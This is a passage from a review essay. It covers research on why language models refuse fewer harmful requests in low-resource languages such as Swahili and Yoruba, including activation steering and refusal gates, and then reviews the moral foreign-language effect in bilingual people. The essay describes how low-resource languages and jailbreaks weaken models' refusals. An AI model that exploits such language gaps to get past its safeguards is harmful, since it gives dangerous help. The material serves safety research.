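A model may distinguish harmful Swahili requests from harmless ones and still answer most of the harmful ones. Two of the four explanations would produce this result. The harm signal may be weaker than in English, or it may be just as strong while the step from recognising harm to refusing fails. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to measure the harm signal separately from refusal.

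### Harm and refusal at different tokens

In 2025, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* examined models' mistakes. The researchers collected harmful instructions that models had answered and harmless ones they had refused. They then compared the models' activations on these instructions with those on instructions the models had handled correctly.

The researchers took activations at the last token of the user's text and at the last of the markers that chat software adds after it to show that the user's turn is over. They chose these two positions because models refused harmful instructions much less often when the markers were missing, which suggested that refusal forms at the markers.

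At the last token of the instruction, activations grouped by whether the instruction was harmful. Harmful instructions that a model had answered lay closer to the harmful ones it had refused than to the harmless ones. At the final marker, activations grouped by whether the model had answered or refused, so the same instructions lay closer to the harmless ones it had also answered. If the model had answered them because it mistook them for harmless, they should have been close to the harmless ones at both tokens.

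The harmfulness and refusal directions were also nearly at right angles in Llama 2, with a cosine of about 0.1. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless instructions, so refusals didn't distinguish what the two directions represent. The researchers therefore followed each instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For an instruction to make a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction didn't change it.

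This evidence is stronger for the harmfulness direction than for the refusal direction. When the instruction was to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", so the direction may only make negative words more likely. In reply to a reader's question, Zhao and colleagues accept that it may trigger the words of a refusal rather than a decision to decline.

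The harm signal was harder to disrupt than refusal. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while the harm signal stayed strong, and retraining models to accept harmful instructions barely changed the harm signal. In Qwen2, a detector based on the harm signal correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to screen requests. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that links the harm and refusal signals more closely to make models safer.

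A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it. These cases involved jailbreaks, retraining or occasional mistakes, but a low-resource language might have a similar effect on ordinary requests.

### A shifted scale or a lost distinction

A model can refuse fewer harmful requests because its harmfulness scores have all dropped, or because harmful and harmless requests now score alike. As an invented example, suppose that the scores for harmful and harmless requests each follow a bell curve with a variance of 1. In English, harmful requests average 3 and harmless ones 0, and the model refuses any request that scores above 1.5. It therefore refuses 93% of harmful requests and 7% of harmless ones.

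In another language, harmful requests average 1.4 and harmless ones −1.0. With the same threshold, the model refuses only 46% of harmful requests. For bell curves like these, the AUC depends only on the gap between the averages:

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_H - \mu_N}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\mu_H$ and $\mu_N$ are the average harmful and harmless scores, and $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. The gap narrows from 3 to 2.4, so the AUC falls only from 0.98 to 0.96. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 restores refusal to 88%.

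The gap between harmful and harmless requests is narrower in the second language. This loss of discrimination accounts for the drop from 93% to 88%, which changing the threshold can't undo without causing more refusals of harmless requests. The midpoint between the two groups has also fallen, from 1.5 to 0.2. This shift accounts for the other 42 percentage points, and changing the threshold corrects it.

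A third case has the same harmful average, 1.4, but harmless requests average 1.0.

| Invented case | AUC | Threshold 1.5: harmful refused | Threshold 1.5: harmless refused | Threshold 0.2: harmful refused | Threshold 0.2: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.98 | 93% | 7% | Over 99% | 42% |
| Shifted scale | 0.96 | 46% | 1% | 88% | 12% |
| Lost distinction | 0.61 | 46% | 31% | 88% | 79% |

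The last two cases look the same if we count only refusals of harmful requests. The lower threshold fixes the first but makes the model refuse almost everything in the second. It would also work badly in English, where the model would refuse 42% of harmless requests, so each language may need its own.

### Refusals in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues looked for a shifted scale in ten high-resource, seven medium-resource and six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). The table shows the average share of harmful requests each model refused.

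| Resource level | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 85.6% | 94.5% | 83.5% | 87.9% |
| Medium | 74.4% | 92.5% | 69.8% | 78.9% |
| Low | 28.8% | 70.3% | 32.5% | 43.9% |

In the low-resource languages, the models refused an average of 9.8% of harmless requests, or 6.5% excluding Yoruba. The main change was that they answered many more harmful requests.

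But a downward shift can't be the full explanation. In the invented example, the shift made refusals of harmless requests rarer, but here they rose from about 1% in high-resource languages to 9.8%. Either the models were worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or they declined some harmless requests for another reason, such as not understanding them.

The figures also don't show how often the models gave dangerous help, because the judge, GPT-4o mini, was told to count garbled or irrelevant replies as non-refusals unless they clearly declined. Human annotators checked 600 responses in the low-resource languages and agreed with the judge on 92.5%. In 32 of the 45 disagreements, the judge counted a refusal where the annotators saw none, so the true refusal rates may be slightly lower than reported.

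The choice of judge mattered most outside the low-resource group. Llama refused 57.0% of harmful requests in Japanese according to GPT-4o mini, but about 95% according to PolyGuard, a multilingual safety classifier. Across four of the low-resource languages, replacing GPT-4o mini with another classifier, Qwen3Guard, changed each model's average refusal rate for harmful requests by less than four percentage points. The steep fall in refusals in those languages therefore doesn't seem to depend on using GPT-4o mini as the judge.

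### Lower scores along a shared direction

Aziz and colleagues scored requests along their direction from the ten high-resource languages. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance even in the weakest low-resource cases. But in all three models, harmful requests scored lower on average in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

The researchers then added increasing amounts of the direction to Qwen's activations. Refusals of harmful requests rose in the low-resource languages, but they peaked at a larger addition than in high-resource languages. A shifted scale predicts this, because a request that starts further below the threshold needs a larger addition to cross it. A fault in the later step could produce the same result if a stronger signal can overcome it.

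It is also unclear what the scores measure. Aziz and colleagues took activations at the final token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations group by whether the model will answer or refuse. A low score may therefore partly reflect that the model is about to answer, rather than that it detects little harm. But Qwen answers most Swahili requests, both harmful and harmless, so the two kinds would have similar scores if the scores reflected only the coming response. The direction probably captures both harm and refusal.

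The AUCs are also high because the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, which are easy to distinguish from harmful ones. In Balani and Panda's tests, the AUC for Swahili in the same Qwen model fell sharply when the harmless requests resembled harmful ones.

### Resetting the threshold

If the scale has shifted, a few examples in the target language should be enough to find a better threshold. Aziz and colleagues tested this with a gate, a small classifier that flags requests as harmful based on the model's activations. They kept the direction from high-resource languages and chose the threshold that best separated harmful from harmless requests in a handful of target-language examples.

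In Qwen and Llama, thresholds taken from high-resource languages often worked poorly for lower-resource ones. One or two examples of each kind were often enough to correct them, and the researchers put the useful range at one to four. Computing a new direction from the same examples usually worked less well than correcting the threshold, so the existing direction was useful in these languages even where its threshold was wrong.

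The gate often worked for other low-resource languages when calibrated on just one. In Gemma, its average F1 score, which penalises both missed harmful requests and false alarms, was 0.912 in the language used for calibration and 0.908 in the others. In Qwen, the scores were 0.843 and 0.792. This suggests that the shift is similar across many low-resource languages, at least in Gemma.

Classifying requests correctly doesn't make a model refuse them, so the researchers used a gate to control steering. The gate used the directions from the ten high-resource languages separately instead of averaging them. When it flagged a request as harmful, the system added the averaged direction to the model's activations. Otherwise, the system removed that direction to discourage refusal. The steering strength was the gap between high harmful scores and low harmless scores in high-resource languages.

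The researchers measured success by selectivity, the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each target language, the system refused 67.2% of harmful requests and 12.7% of harmless ones, a selectivity of 54.5 points. The best existing steering method, CAST, reached 33.6 with the same number of examples, no overall improvement on the unmodified models' average of 34.0.

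| Model | Unmodified | Steering with high-resource data only | Steering with 32 examples of each kind added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

Aziz and colleagues present the system as a recalibration of what the models already represent. The selectivity figures support this best for Llama, which got worse with high-resource data alone and improved greatly with examples in the target language. In Qwen and Gemma, most of the gain came before the gate was given any such examples, so adding or removing the direction seems to have mattered more for them than fitting a threshold to the language.

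The steering didn't noticeably damage the models' general knowledge. Their average scores on the Global-MMLU exam stayed the same or rose by less than one percentage point in the four low-resource languages it covers.

### Requests that stayed unrefused

Even with the full system, the models did not refuse about a third of harmful requests in low-resource languages. In some cases the gate had not flagged the request. In others it had, and the system had added the direction, but the model still did not refuse.

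| Model | Refused | Missed by the gate and not refused | Flagged and steered but not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.6% | 12.0% | 25.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.8% | 8.6% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 25.9% | 26.2% |

Nearly all of Gemma's remaining failures were requests that the gate had missed, so a more accurate gate could fix most of them. About two-thirds of Qwen's remaining failures were requests that the gate had correctly flagged. In Amharic, the gate flagged 83.6% of harmful requests, but Qwen still refused fewer than half of all harmful requests after the push.

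This looks like a failure in the step from recognising harm to refusing, but there are two other possible explanations. The push may have been too small for Amharic, because the researchers set its size using high-resource languages. Qwen may also have produced garbled text, which the judge would normally have counted as a non-refusal. Qwen's Global-MMLU score in Amharic was 26.2%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

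IndoSafety is a test set of requests that native speakers wrote or edited in standard and colloquial Indonesian and three regional languages. Without steering, Qwen refused 6.0% of the harmful requests, Gemma 14.9% and Llama 16.2%. When Aziz and colleagues added the direction to every request, regardless of the gate's output, the rates rose to 71.5%, 92.7% and 62.4%. Llama already refused 60.4% when the gate selected which requests to steer, so the gate caused very few of its remaining failures to refuse.

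The failures were more common on requests about local religious, ethnic and political sensitivities. The gate missed only about 3% of these requests, but after the push, Qwen still did not refuse 39.4%, Llama 49.8% and Gemma 8.2%.

Weak signals seem to explain some of the remaining failures on the main test set. For all three models, the harmful requests that the model still did not refuse were, on average, closer to the gate's threshold than those the system had corrected.

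### Harmless twins in 18 languages

Ifebi and colleagues used a harder comparison in *Minionese*. They rewrote each of 385 harmful requests as a harmless one with a similar structure and length. For example, a request for a letter inciting violence towards a group became a request for a letter encouraging peace and support. They then translated both versions with Google Translate and tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B.

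Llama failed to refuse about 8% of the translated harmful requests in high-resource languages and more than 70% in the two lowest resource groups. Refusal was unusually weak in Swahili, which the researchers class as mid-resource. Qwen failed to refuse 96% of harmful Swahili requests and Aya 95%.

The researchers tested whether the models' activations still contained information about harm by training a simple classifier, or probe, on the activations in each language and testing it on other requests in the same language. In the high-resource and mid-resource languages, the AUC was at least 0.85 from the early layers onwards. Qwen's activations therefore contained usable information about harm in Swahili even though the model refused almost nothing.

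In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes' AUC fell close to chance in the late layers of all three models. This looks more like the models losing the distinction between harmful and harmless requests than shifting the scores of both. However, the probes read the final token, where in other languages they may partly detect the coming refusal. Llama refused none of the harmful requests in Yoruba, so the probes had no refusal to detect in its late layers. This can't fully explain the drop, because the probes still worked in Swahili, where refusals were also very rare.

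The Yoruba result doesn't contradict the high AUCs that Aziz and colleagues report, because they used ordinary instructions instead of matched twins and took activations from earlier layers. A model may distinguish a Yoruba request about violence from one about cooking, but not from a similar request about peace.

### Conflicting measures of Swahili in Qwen

The studies give very different pictures of how Qwen2.5-7B represents harm in Swahili.

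| Measure | Result in Swahili | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| AUC along the direction from ten languages | Far above chance | Translations of ordinary English instructions |
| AUC of a probe trained in Swahili | At least 0.85 | Matched twins |
| Silhouette score | Well below other mid-resource languages | Matched twins |
| Retained component | −1.1% | Unrelated Swahili instructions |

The first AUC shows that a direction taken from other languages also ranks harmful Swahili requests above harmless ones fairly well. The second shows only that some direction can do this, because the probe could learn a new direction from Swahili examples. Neither AUC shows whether harmful requests score high enough to trigger refusal.

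A silhouette score can be low even when the AUC is high, because it also depends on how much requests vary within each group. Suppose two groups of requests are four standard deviations apart along one direction, but also vary by one standard deviation in each of 99 directions unrelated to harm. The AUC along that first direction is above 0.99. The typical distance between two requests is 14.1 if they are in the same group and 14.7 if they are in different groups, so the silhouette score is only about 0.04.

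Ifebi and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only the part of each activation along harm-related directions. But even along a single direction, an AUC of 0.85 corresponds to a silhouette score of only about 0.26 if the values along it follow bell curves. So a probe could still work in Swahili despite the low silhouette score.

The negative retained component is harder to reconcile with the others, because it would normally mean an AUC below 0.5 when the prompts, layer and direction are the same. The most likely cause is that Oppong and colleagues took their harmless prompts from different sources in English and Swahili, as described earlier.

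Suppose harmful English requests score 5 points higher than harmless ones. In Swahili, harmful requests average 2 and translations of the same harmless requests average −1. The difference is 3, so the retained component is 3/5, or 60%. If researchers instead compare the harmful requests with unrelated Swahili sentences that happen to average 2.1, the difference is −0.1 and the retained component is −2%, even though the model represents the harmful requests the same way in both cases.

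The choice of layer can add to such conflicts. Ivanova found that the signal for Bashkir and Tajik was most like the English one at other layers. For Swahili in Qwen, the AUCs are the best evidence on whether information about harm is present, because both used harmless prompts that matched across languages. LASA's interpreter succeeded in Swahili, which also suggests that the information is there.

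### Weak salience or failure to act?

Harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages than in English, so Aziz and colleagues overstate their results when they call these failures "action failures, not representation failures" in their title. If the fault lay only in acting on the harm signal, the scores should be equally high. The researchers are more cautious in their conclusion, where they acknowledge that the scores can weaken or shift.

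"Weak salience" describes the results better overall. The models usually retain enough information to separate harmful requests from ordinary harmless ones, but that information has less influence on the response, and strengthening it restores many refusals. Gemma fits this description best because it almost always refused when the gate flagged a request and the system added the direction.

Qwen and Llama probably also have trouble with the later step, because the same push often failed to make them refuse. For Yoruba and Zulu, neither description is enough if the models can't reliably distinguish a harmful request from its harmless counterpart.

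A more direct test, by Ifebi and colleagues, measured harm at the last token of the instruction and refusal at the end of the prompt, then compared the two signals across languages. If weak harm signals were the main cause of missing refusals, languages with stronger harm signals should also have stronger refusal signals. This held in Qwen, where the correlation was 0.53, but the correlation was −0.68 in Llama and −0.79 in Aya. Weak harm signals alone can't easily explain the negative correlations, although differences in wording between languages could also affect the measurements.

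## Do bilingual people react less to harm in a second language?

People's choices can be as hard to interpret as models' responses. Someone who accepts harm described in a second language may have missed it, noticed it but reacted weakly, or reacted strongly and accepted it anyway. Psychologists have measured bodily reactions, moral choices and ratings of wrongness, but rarely all three in the same people.

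### Pupils and sweat

Emotional arousal makes people's pupils widen and makes them sweat slightly, and they can't easily control either reaction. Sweat makes skin conduct electricity better, so electrodes on the fingers can detect a reaction the person doesn't notice. But mental effort has similar effects, and reading in a second language usually takes more effort.

To allow for this, researchers compare reactions to emotional and neutral material within each language. Let $E_1$ and $N_1$ be the average reactions to emotional and neutral material in the first language, and $E_2$ and $N_2$ those in the second. The quantity of interest is:

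$$(E_2 - N_2) - (E_1 - N_1)$$

If the extra effort adds the same amount to $E_2$ and $N_2$, it cancels out. A negative result means the contrast between emotional and neutral material is smaller in the second language, which can happen in two ways. Suppose emotional words widen the pupil by 10 units in the first language and neutral words by 4. If the figures in the second language are 7 and 4, the result is −3 because emotional words have less effect. If they are 10 and 7, the result is also −3, but because neutral words have more effect.

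Iacozza, Costa and Duñabeitia (2017), in *What do your eyes reveal about your foreign language?*, tested 54 native Spanish speakers who had learned English as a foreign language. They randomly assigned each person to read 40 sentences aloud in Spanish or English. Half the sentences were negative, such as one about a hostile terrorist with a toxic bomb. The others were neutral with the same structure, such as one about a receptionist with a petition.

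Pupils were wider for negative sentences in both languages, by 0.31 standard deviations in Spanish and 0.14 in English, so the reaction was about half as strong in the foreign language. This estimate is rough because the difference between the languages was only just statistically significant (p = 0.05).

Participants also rated each sentence's emotional impact from 1 to 7. Negative sentences averaged 5.4 in Spanish and 5.5 in English, while neutral ones averaged 1.7 and 1.8. The English readers evidently knew which sentences were disturbing, even though their pupils reacted less. However, sentences about terrorists and receptionists are so different that these ratings might not show a subtler loss of recognition.

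*Pupillary responses to affective words in bilinguals' first versus second language* (Toivo and Scheepers, 2019) used single words instead, such as "riot" and "swamp". The study tested 32 Finnish and 32 German speakers in both their first language and English. Each word appeared for at most a quarter of a second, and participants then pressed a button to show whether they had recognised it and its meaning. On average, they reported recognising 98% of the words.

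Participants' pupils widened more for arousing words than for calm ones in their first language, but there was no reliable difference in English. The same English words did produce the difference in 32 native English speakers, so they were not simply too bland. The arousing words were somewhat longer, rarer, more abstract and more negative than the calm ones despite the efforts of the researchers, who had tried to match them and corrected statistically for the remaining differences.

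The contrast shrank mainly because calm words widened the pupils more in English than in the first language, while arousing words widened them about equally in both. This resembles the second case in the invented example, so greater effort may explain part of the result. Toivo and Scheepers acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

### Reprimands, sad stories and the threat of a shock

The best-known skin-conductance experiments, by Harris, Caldwell-Harris and their colleagues, used insults, taboo words, endearments and childhood reprimands such as "That's not nice". According to Toivo and Scheepers, these phrases generally produced stronger responses than neutral ones, but this effect was weaker in the second language. The difference between languages was larger for people who learned the second language later.

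But Mandarin speakers reacted about equally in Mandarin and English, except that endearments had more effect in English. Toivo and Scheepers also report that late Spanish–English and Turkish–English bilinguals reacted more strongly to endearments and taboo words in their second language. The researchers who ran these experiments suggested that cultures differ in how openly people express emotion.

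Iacozza and colleagues point out that a reprimand in the first language may remind someone of being told off as a child, so the reaction could come from the memory rather than from reading or hearing that language now.

In *On Modality Effects in Bilingual Emotional Language Processing*, Jankowiak and Korpal (2017) measured skin responses in 27 Polish students with advanced English as they read or heard short stories about events such as the death of a relative or physical abuse. Written stories produced 7.7 responses per minute in Polish and 5.1 in English. Recorded stories produced 6.1 and 5.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

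The students reacted less to the English stories, but these still produced more responses than neutral descriptions of cities. Their answers to a questionnaire about their current mood didn't differ between languages. Jankowiak and Korpal suggest that some students may have reported the sadness they thought the researchers expected, which would hide a real difference in feeling.

A second language may also affect reactions to things other than words. *Native and non-native language contexts differently modulate mood-driven electrodermal activity* (Naranowicz, Jankowiak and Behnke, 2022) describes an experiment by García-Palacios and colleagues on fear conditioning, in which people learn to fear something harmless because they associate it with danger. Participants repeatedly saw a neutral stimulus while under threat of a mild electric shock. The threat widened their pupils and increased their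 skin responses, but less so when the experiment was in their second language.

Naranowicz and colleagues ran a related experiment with film clips that had no storyline. Between clips, Polish–English bilinguals read neutral sentences in one of their two languages. Those reading Polish had more skin responses during unpleasant clips than during pleasant ones, while those reading English showed no such difference. But both groups had almost the same average score for unpleasant clips (0.75 in Polish and 0.70 in English). They differed mainly on pleasant clips, which scored 0.28 in Polish and 0.83 in English.

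This resembles the result for calm words in English. In both experiments, people's physical reactions to disturbing and harmless material differed less in the second language, but their reactions to the disturbing material weren't clearly weaker. The experiments therefore don't establish that a second language simply makes people react less to harm. For a model, the closest parallel would be a smaller gap between the scores of harmful and harmless requests, rather than a drop in both.

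### Languages learned in daily life

The weaker reaction seems to depend on how people learned the second language. Naranowicz and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which people who had learned it in class typically reacted more to emotional phrases than to neutral ones, but only in their first language. People who had learned it through everyday contact often showed no difference between their languages. Jankowiak and Korpal report a similar result for early bilinguals, whose reactions to taboo words and reprimands were about as strong in one language as in the other.

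Experiments that time people's responses have also given mixed results. In the emotional Stroop test, people name the colour a word appears in, and emotional words can slow them down. Toivo and Scheepers list several experiments in which this delay was the same in both languages, and others in which it was longer in the first language.

Later immersion in a second language doesn't necessarily produce the full reaction. Toivo and Scheepers's participants reacted less strongly in English even though they were studying in it at the University of Glasgow and had spent an average of more than two years in English-speaking countries. They had started learning English at about age 8 or 9, so their starting age or their early years of learning it at school may have mattered more than later use.

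### The footbridge and the switch

The footbridge results given earlier, 18% in the native language and 44% in a foreign one, come from the second of two experiments by Costa and colleagues. In the first, they tested 317 people from four groups with different language pairs. The share who would push the man rose from 20% in the native language to 33% in the foreign one.

The share rose in all four groups, but by very different amounts. None of the Korean speakers would push him when they read the dilemma in Korean, compared with 7.5% in English. In a group of 18 people learning Hebrew in Israel, the share rose from 10% to 75%, which the researchers attribute to the small sample. Without that group, the overall share rose from 21% to 31%.

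The second experiment, with 725 students, added the switch dilemma, in which a person can divert the train onto another track, where it will kill one person instead of five. Most people find this easier to accept than pushing someone. About the same share of students would divert the train when asked in their native language (81%) as in a foreign one (80%).

The switch dilemma helps to rule out random answers. If everyone chose at random, about half would accept the sacrifice, so random answers would pull the footbridge figure up towards 50% and the switch figure down towards it. To raise the footbridge figure from 18% to 44%, about 81% of the foreign-language readers would have had to answer at random:

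$$\frac{44 - 18}{50 - 18} \approx 0.81$$

The same proportion of random answers would have lowered the switch figure from 81% to about 56%, yet it barely changed.

The results also don't fit the idea that either English or Spanish itself makes people more willing to sacrifice someone. Native Spanish speakers chose to push the man more often in English (47%) than in Spanish (19%). Native English speakers did so more often in Spanish (40%) than in English (18%).

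One weakness is that all the students in a classroom used the same language. Differences between classes in willingness to accept the sacrifice could therefore have exaggerated or hidden the effect of language, and the researchers' statistical test treated each student as independent. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the switch result may also partly reflect a ceiling. With 81% already accepting the sacrifice, a foreign language had less room to increase the figure.

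### How large is the effect?

Psychologists call this pattern the moral foreign-language effect. To combine experiments, they often use Hedges's g, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. For yes-or-no choices, a common approximation is:

$$g \approx \frac{\sqrt{3}}{\pi}\,\ln\left(\frac{p_2/(1-p_2)}{p_1/(1-p_1)}\right)$$

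Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of participants who accept the sacrifice in their first language and in the foreign language. The increase from 18% to 44% gives a g of about 0.70.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, have found a much smaller average effect. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) combined 97 results from 9,672 participants. They distinguished between personal dilemmas (such as the footbridge), impersonal dilemmas (such as the switch) and judgements of everyday behaviour. *The foreign language effect on decision-making* (Circi, Gatti and colleagues, 2021) pooled 38 experiments on moral decisions and compared pairs of similar languages with pairs of dissimilar ones.

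| Meta-analysis | Experiments | Effect size (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | All | 0.23 |
| | Personal dilemmas | 0.32 |
| | Impersonal dilemmas | 0.11 |
| | Everyday behaviour | 0.12 |
| Circi and colleagues | All moral decisions | 0.22 |
| | Dissimilar languages, such as English and Spanish | 0.30 |
| | Similar languages, such as English and German | 0.06 |

If 20% of people would push the man in their first language, an effect of 0.23 would raise this to about 28%, and an effect of 0.32 to about 31%. The effects for impersonal dilemmas, everyday behaviour and similar languages were not statistically significant.

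The size of the effect may also depend on how people answer. For impersonal dilemmas, Zhu and colleagues found an effect of 0.27 when participants used a scale with several points, but only 0.05 when they chose between two options. A foreign language may therefore shift people's views on the switch dilemma without changing many of their final choices.

Other pooled results also broadly show that the effect is most reliable in the footbridge dilemma. Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura (2022), in *Not all bilinguals are the same*, confirmed the effect in footbridge dilemmas, though people who knew the foreign language better were less likely to choose the sacrifice. In *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* (2015), Geipel and colleagues combined three of their own studies and found an effect of 0.52 for the footbridge dilemma but no reliable effect for the switch dilemma (0.11).

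Even for personal dilemmas, the effect may be smaller than these figures suggest. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), a review of research on moral dilemmas, cites a meta-analysis in which the effect was below the usual threshold for a small one.

A meta-analysis can also overestimate an effect because positive results are published more often than null ones. A meta-analysis of 91 experiments on moral dilemmas and risky choices found no statistically significant sign of this publication bias. But the experiments' results varied so much that a new experiment could plausibly find no effect or the opposite effect. The meta-analysis also found no reliable difference between personal and impersonal dilemmas.

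### Two preregistered experiments

Preregistration offers some protection against selective reporting, because researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analyses before they collect data. *Does foreign language alter moral judgments?* (Nadarevic, Klein and Dierolf, 2021) describes two preregistered experiments in which native German speakers read dilemmas in German or English. Neither experiment showed an overall effect of language. The table compares their footbridge results with those of Costa and colleagues.

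| Experiment | People who judged the standard footbridge dilemma | Accepted the push: first language | Accepted the push: foreign language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa and colleagues, experiment 1 | 317 | 20% | 33% |
| Costa and colleagues, experiment 2 | 725 | 18% | 44% |
| Nadarevic and colleagues, experiment 1 | 64 | 17% | 4% |
| Nadarevic and colleagues, experiment 2 | 124 | 19% | 24% |

In the first preregistered experiment, each participant judged four versions of each of eight dilemmas. More people accepted the harmful act in English in only one dilemma, about torturing a suspected kidnapper to find missing children, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The second experiment had 505 participants, but only 124 saw the standard versions, in which a harmful act brings the greater benefit. Torture was again the exception, with 72% accepting it in English and 54% in German.

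That difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). With four dilemmas, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one will look significant even if language has no effect. But torture also stood out in the first experiment, so the result isn't easy to dismiss.

These experiments are stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one. A sample of 124 people would probably have been enough to detect an increase of 26 percentage points in the footbridge dilemma. But researchers would need about 300 people in each language group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.23 on a single measure. German and English are also similar languages, and Circi and colleagues found almost no effect when the two languages were similar.

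However, similarity may not be the reason. Nadarevic and colleagues describe an experiment in which Swedish speakers showed the effect in French but not in English or Norwegian, which are closer to Swedish. The participants also read French less well, so the experiment can't separate similarity from proficiency.

The effect may also fade when people judge many dilemmas in a row. Most experiments with large sets of dilemmas did not find it. In one with 39 dilemmas, Chinese speakers who read them in English showed the effect only for the footbridge dilemma, even though Chinese and English are very different.

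The effect also depends on the dilemma. Geipel and colleagues found it in an impersonal dilemma about a lost wallet but not in a personal one about a crying baby. *Foreign to whom?* tested 196 Italian–English bilinguals and also found that their language background influenced some dilemmas differently from others. A result from the footbridge dilemma therefore can't be generalised to all moral judgement.

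### Judging someone else's sacrifice in Tanzania

Most of these experiments tested people who had learned a foreign language at school. In *Utilitarian moral agents are perceived as braver and more moral*, Białek, Milczarski and colleagues (2025) instead interviewed 103 people in Tanzania whose first language was Chagga and who had learned Swahili, the national language, informally. The researchers randomly assigned participants to hear two stories in either Chagga or Swahili.

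In both stories, a man saves five people from a wildebeest stampede by sacrificing one. In the indirect version, he guides the animals away from the five and towards another villager. In the more direct version, he gets an unsuspecting person to make a loud noise, which draws the stampede towards that person. Participants rated how moral and how brave the man was on ten-point scales.

They rated him 1.15 points more moral and 0.99 points braver in Swahili than in Chagga. The difference didn't clearly depend on how direct the sacrifice was, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate influence. The study wasn't preregistered, and the researchers didn't measure how well participants knew Swahili. They also didn't have anyone check the interpreter's translation, so a difference in wording could have contributed to the difference in ratings.

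Białek and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment with the Hadza, another Tanzanian community. Participants were 6.2 percentage points more willing to make a sacrifice in a foreign language, but the uncertainty range ran from a decrease of about half a point to an increase of 12.8 points.

The Chagga result suggests that learning a language informally doesn't prevent a shift in moral judgement. This is surprising because in the skin-conductance experiments, people who had learned a language in daily life often reacted equally in both languages. The study didn't measure the Chagga speakers' bodily reactions, so they may have reacted less in Swahili, or their moral judgements may have changed without a weaker bodily reaction.

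Participants judged only a man who chose to sacrifice someone to save five people. They may have rated him higher in Swahili because they cared more about saving the five, or because they judged wrongdoing less harshly. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would also need ratings of someone who refused.

### Accepting harm is not failing to see it

A person who would push the man off the footbridge may know that he will die, feel terrible about it and still think that saving five people justifies it. So the fact that people accept such trade-offs more often in a foreign language is not evidence that they fail to notice the harm.

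Nadarevic and colleagues asked participants what would happen to the stranger and the five workmen if they pushed the stranger or did nothing. After excluding anyone who got fewer than half of these questions right, the researchers found that participants correctly answered an average of 13.7 of 16 in German and 13.1 in English across all the dilemmas in the first experiment. The remaining participants therefore understood the consequences about equally well in both languages.

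Ratings of wrongdoing come closer to measuring how people recognise harm, because people usually have no greater good to weigh against the harm. The review *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* (2026) describes studies in which people rated bad behaviour as less wrong or less serious in a foreign language. The behaviour ranged from jumping a queue to killing someone for selfish reasons.

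The evidence for this is also mixed. In the meta-analysis by Zhu and colleagues, the effect on judgements of everyday behaviour was only 0.12 and not statistically significant. The studies in the review may have used examples of behaviour where language affects judgements more, or the average effect may be close to zero.

The review cites a 2025 study by Hu and Navarrete, who found that participants judged black lies more acceptable in a foreign language but white lies less acceptable. General leniency would have made both more acceptable, so the result fits better with people distinguishing less between behaviour that breaks social norms and behaviour that follows them.

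People may also see harm as less serious in a second language when no one has done anything wrong. Hayakawa, Pan and Marian (2021), in *Using a Foreign Language Changes Medical Judgments of Preventative Care*, asked 160 native Mandarin speakers to evaluate descriptions of illnesses and preventive treatments in Chinese or English. Those using English rated the symptoms and the treatments' side effects as less negative. Yet they gave more weight to the stated risks when deciding whether to accept treatment, which would be unlikely if they had simply understood less.

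This is the human result that most resembles weak harm salience. Participants recognised that the symptoms were bad but gave them less weight. However, rating how bad an illness would be isn't a moral judgement, and it doesn't show whether someone would help cause the harm.

### Selfish statements

Hayakawa and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which Caldwell-Harris and Ayçiçeği-Dinn asked participants to rate how much they agreed with selfish and ethical actions while measuring their skin responses. Those using a foreign language agreed more with the selfish actions than those using their native language. Concern for saving more people is an unlikely explanation, because the choice wasn't between one life and five.

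Selfish statements generally produced stronger skin responses than ethical ones, but the difference was smaller in the foreign language, even though overall arousal was higher. Caldwell-Harris and Ayçiçeği-Dinn suggest that the stress and effort of using a foreign language may make it harder for people to notice the gut feeling that something is wrong, or to attribute it to the selfish act, though the feeling itself may be just as strong.

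This could also explain why, in the earlier experiments, calm words and pleasant film clips produced stronger reactions in a second language. But a smaller contrast in skin responses and greater agreement with selfish statements could occur together without one causing the other. *Why Should We Study the Foreign Language Effect* (2023) reports that in most studies designed to test the link, lower arousal did not predict changes in people's decisions.

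### From judgement to behaviour

Changes in moral judgement don't necessarily lead people to behave worse. In a common test of cheating, people roll a die in private and are paid more for reporting higher numbers. *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* describes a 2020 study by Bereby-Meyer and colleagues in which people cheated less in a foreign language. A 2021 study by Alempaki and colleagues found that using a foreign language had no consistent effect on cheating among Chinese and German speakers, although they judged cheating less inappropriate in English than in their native language.

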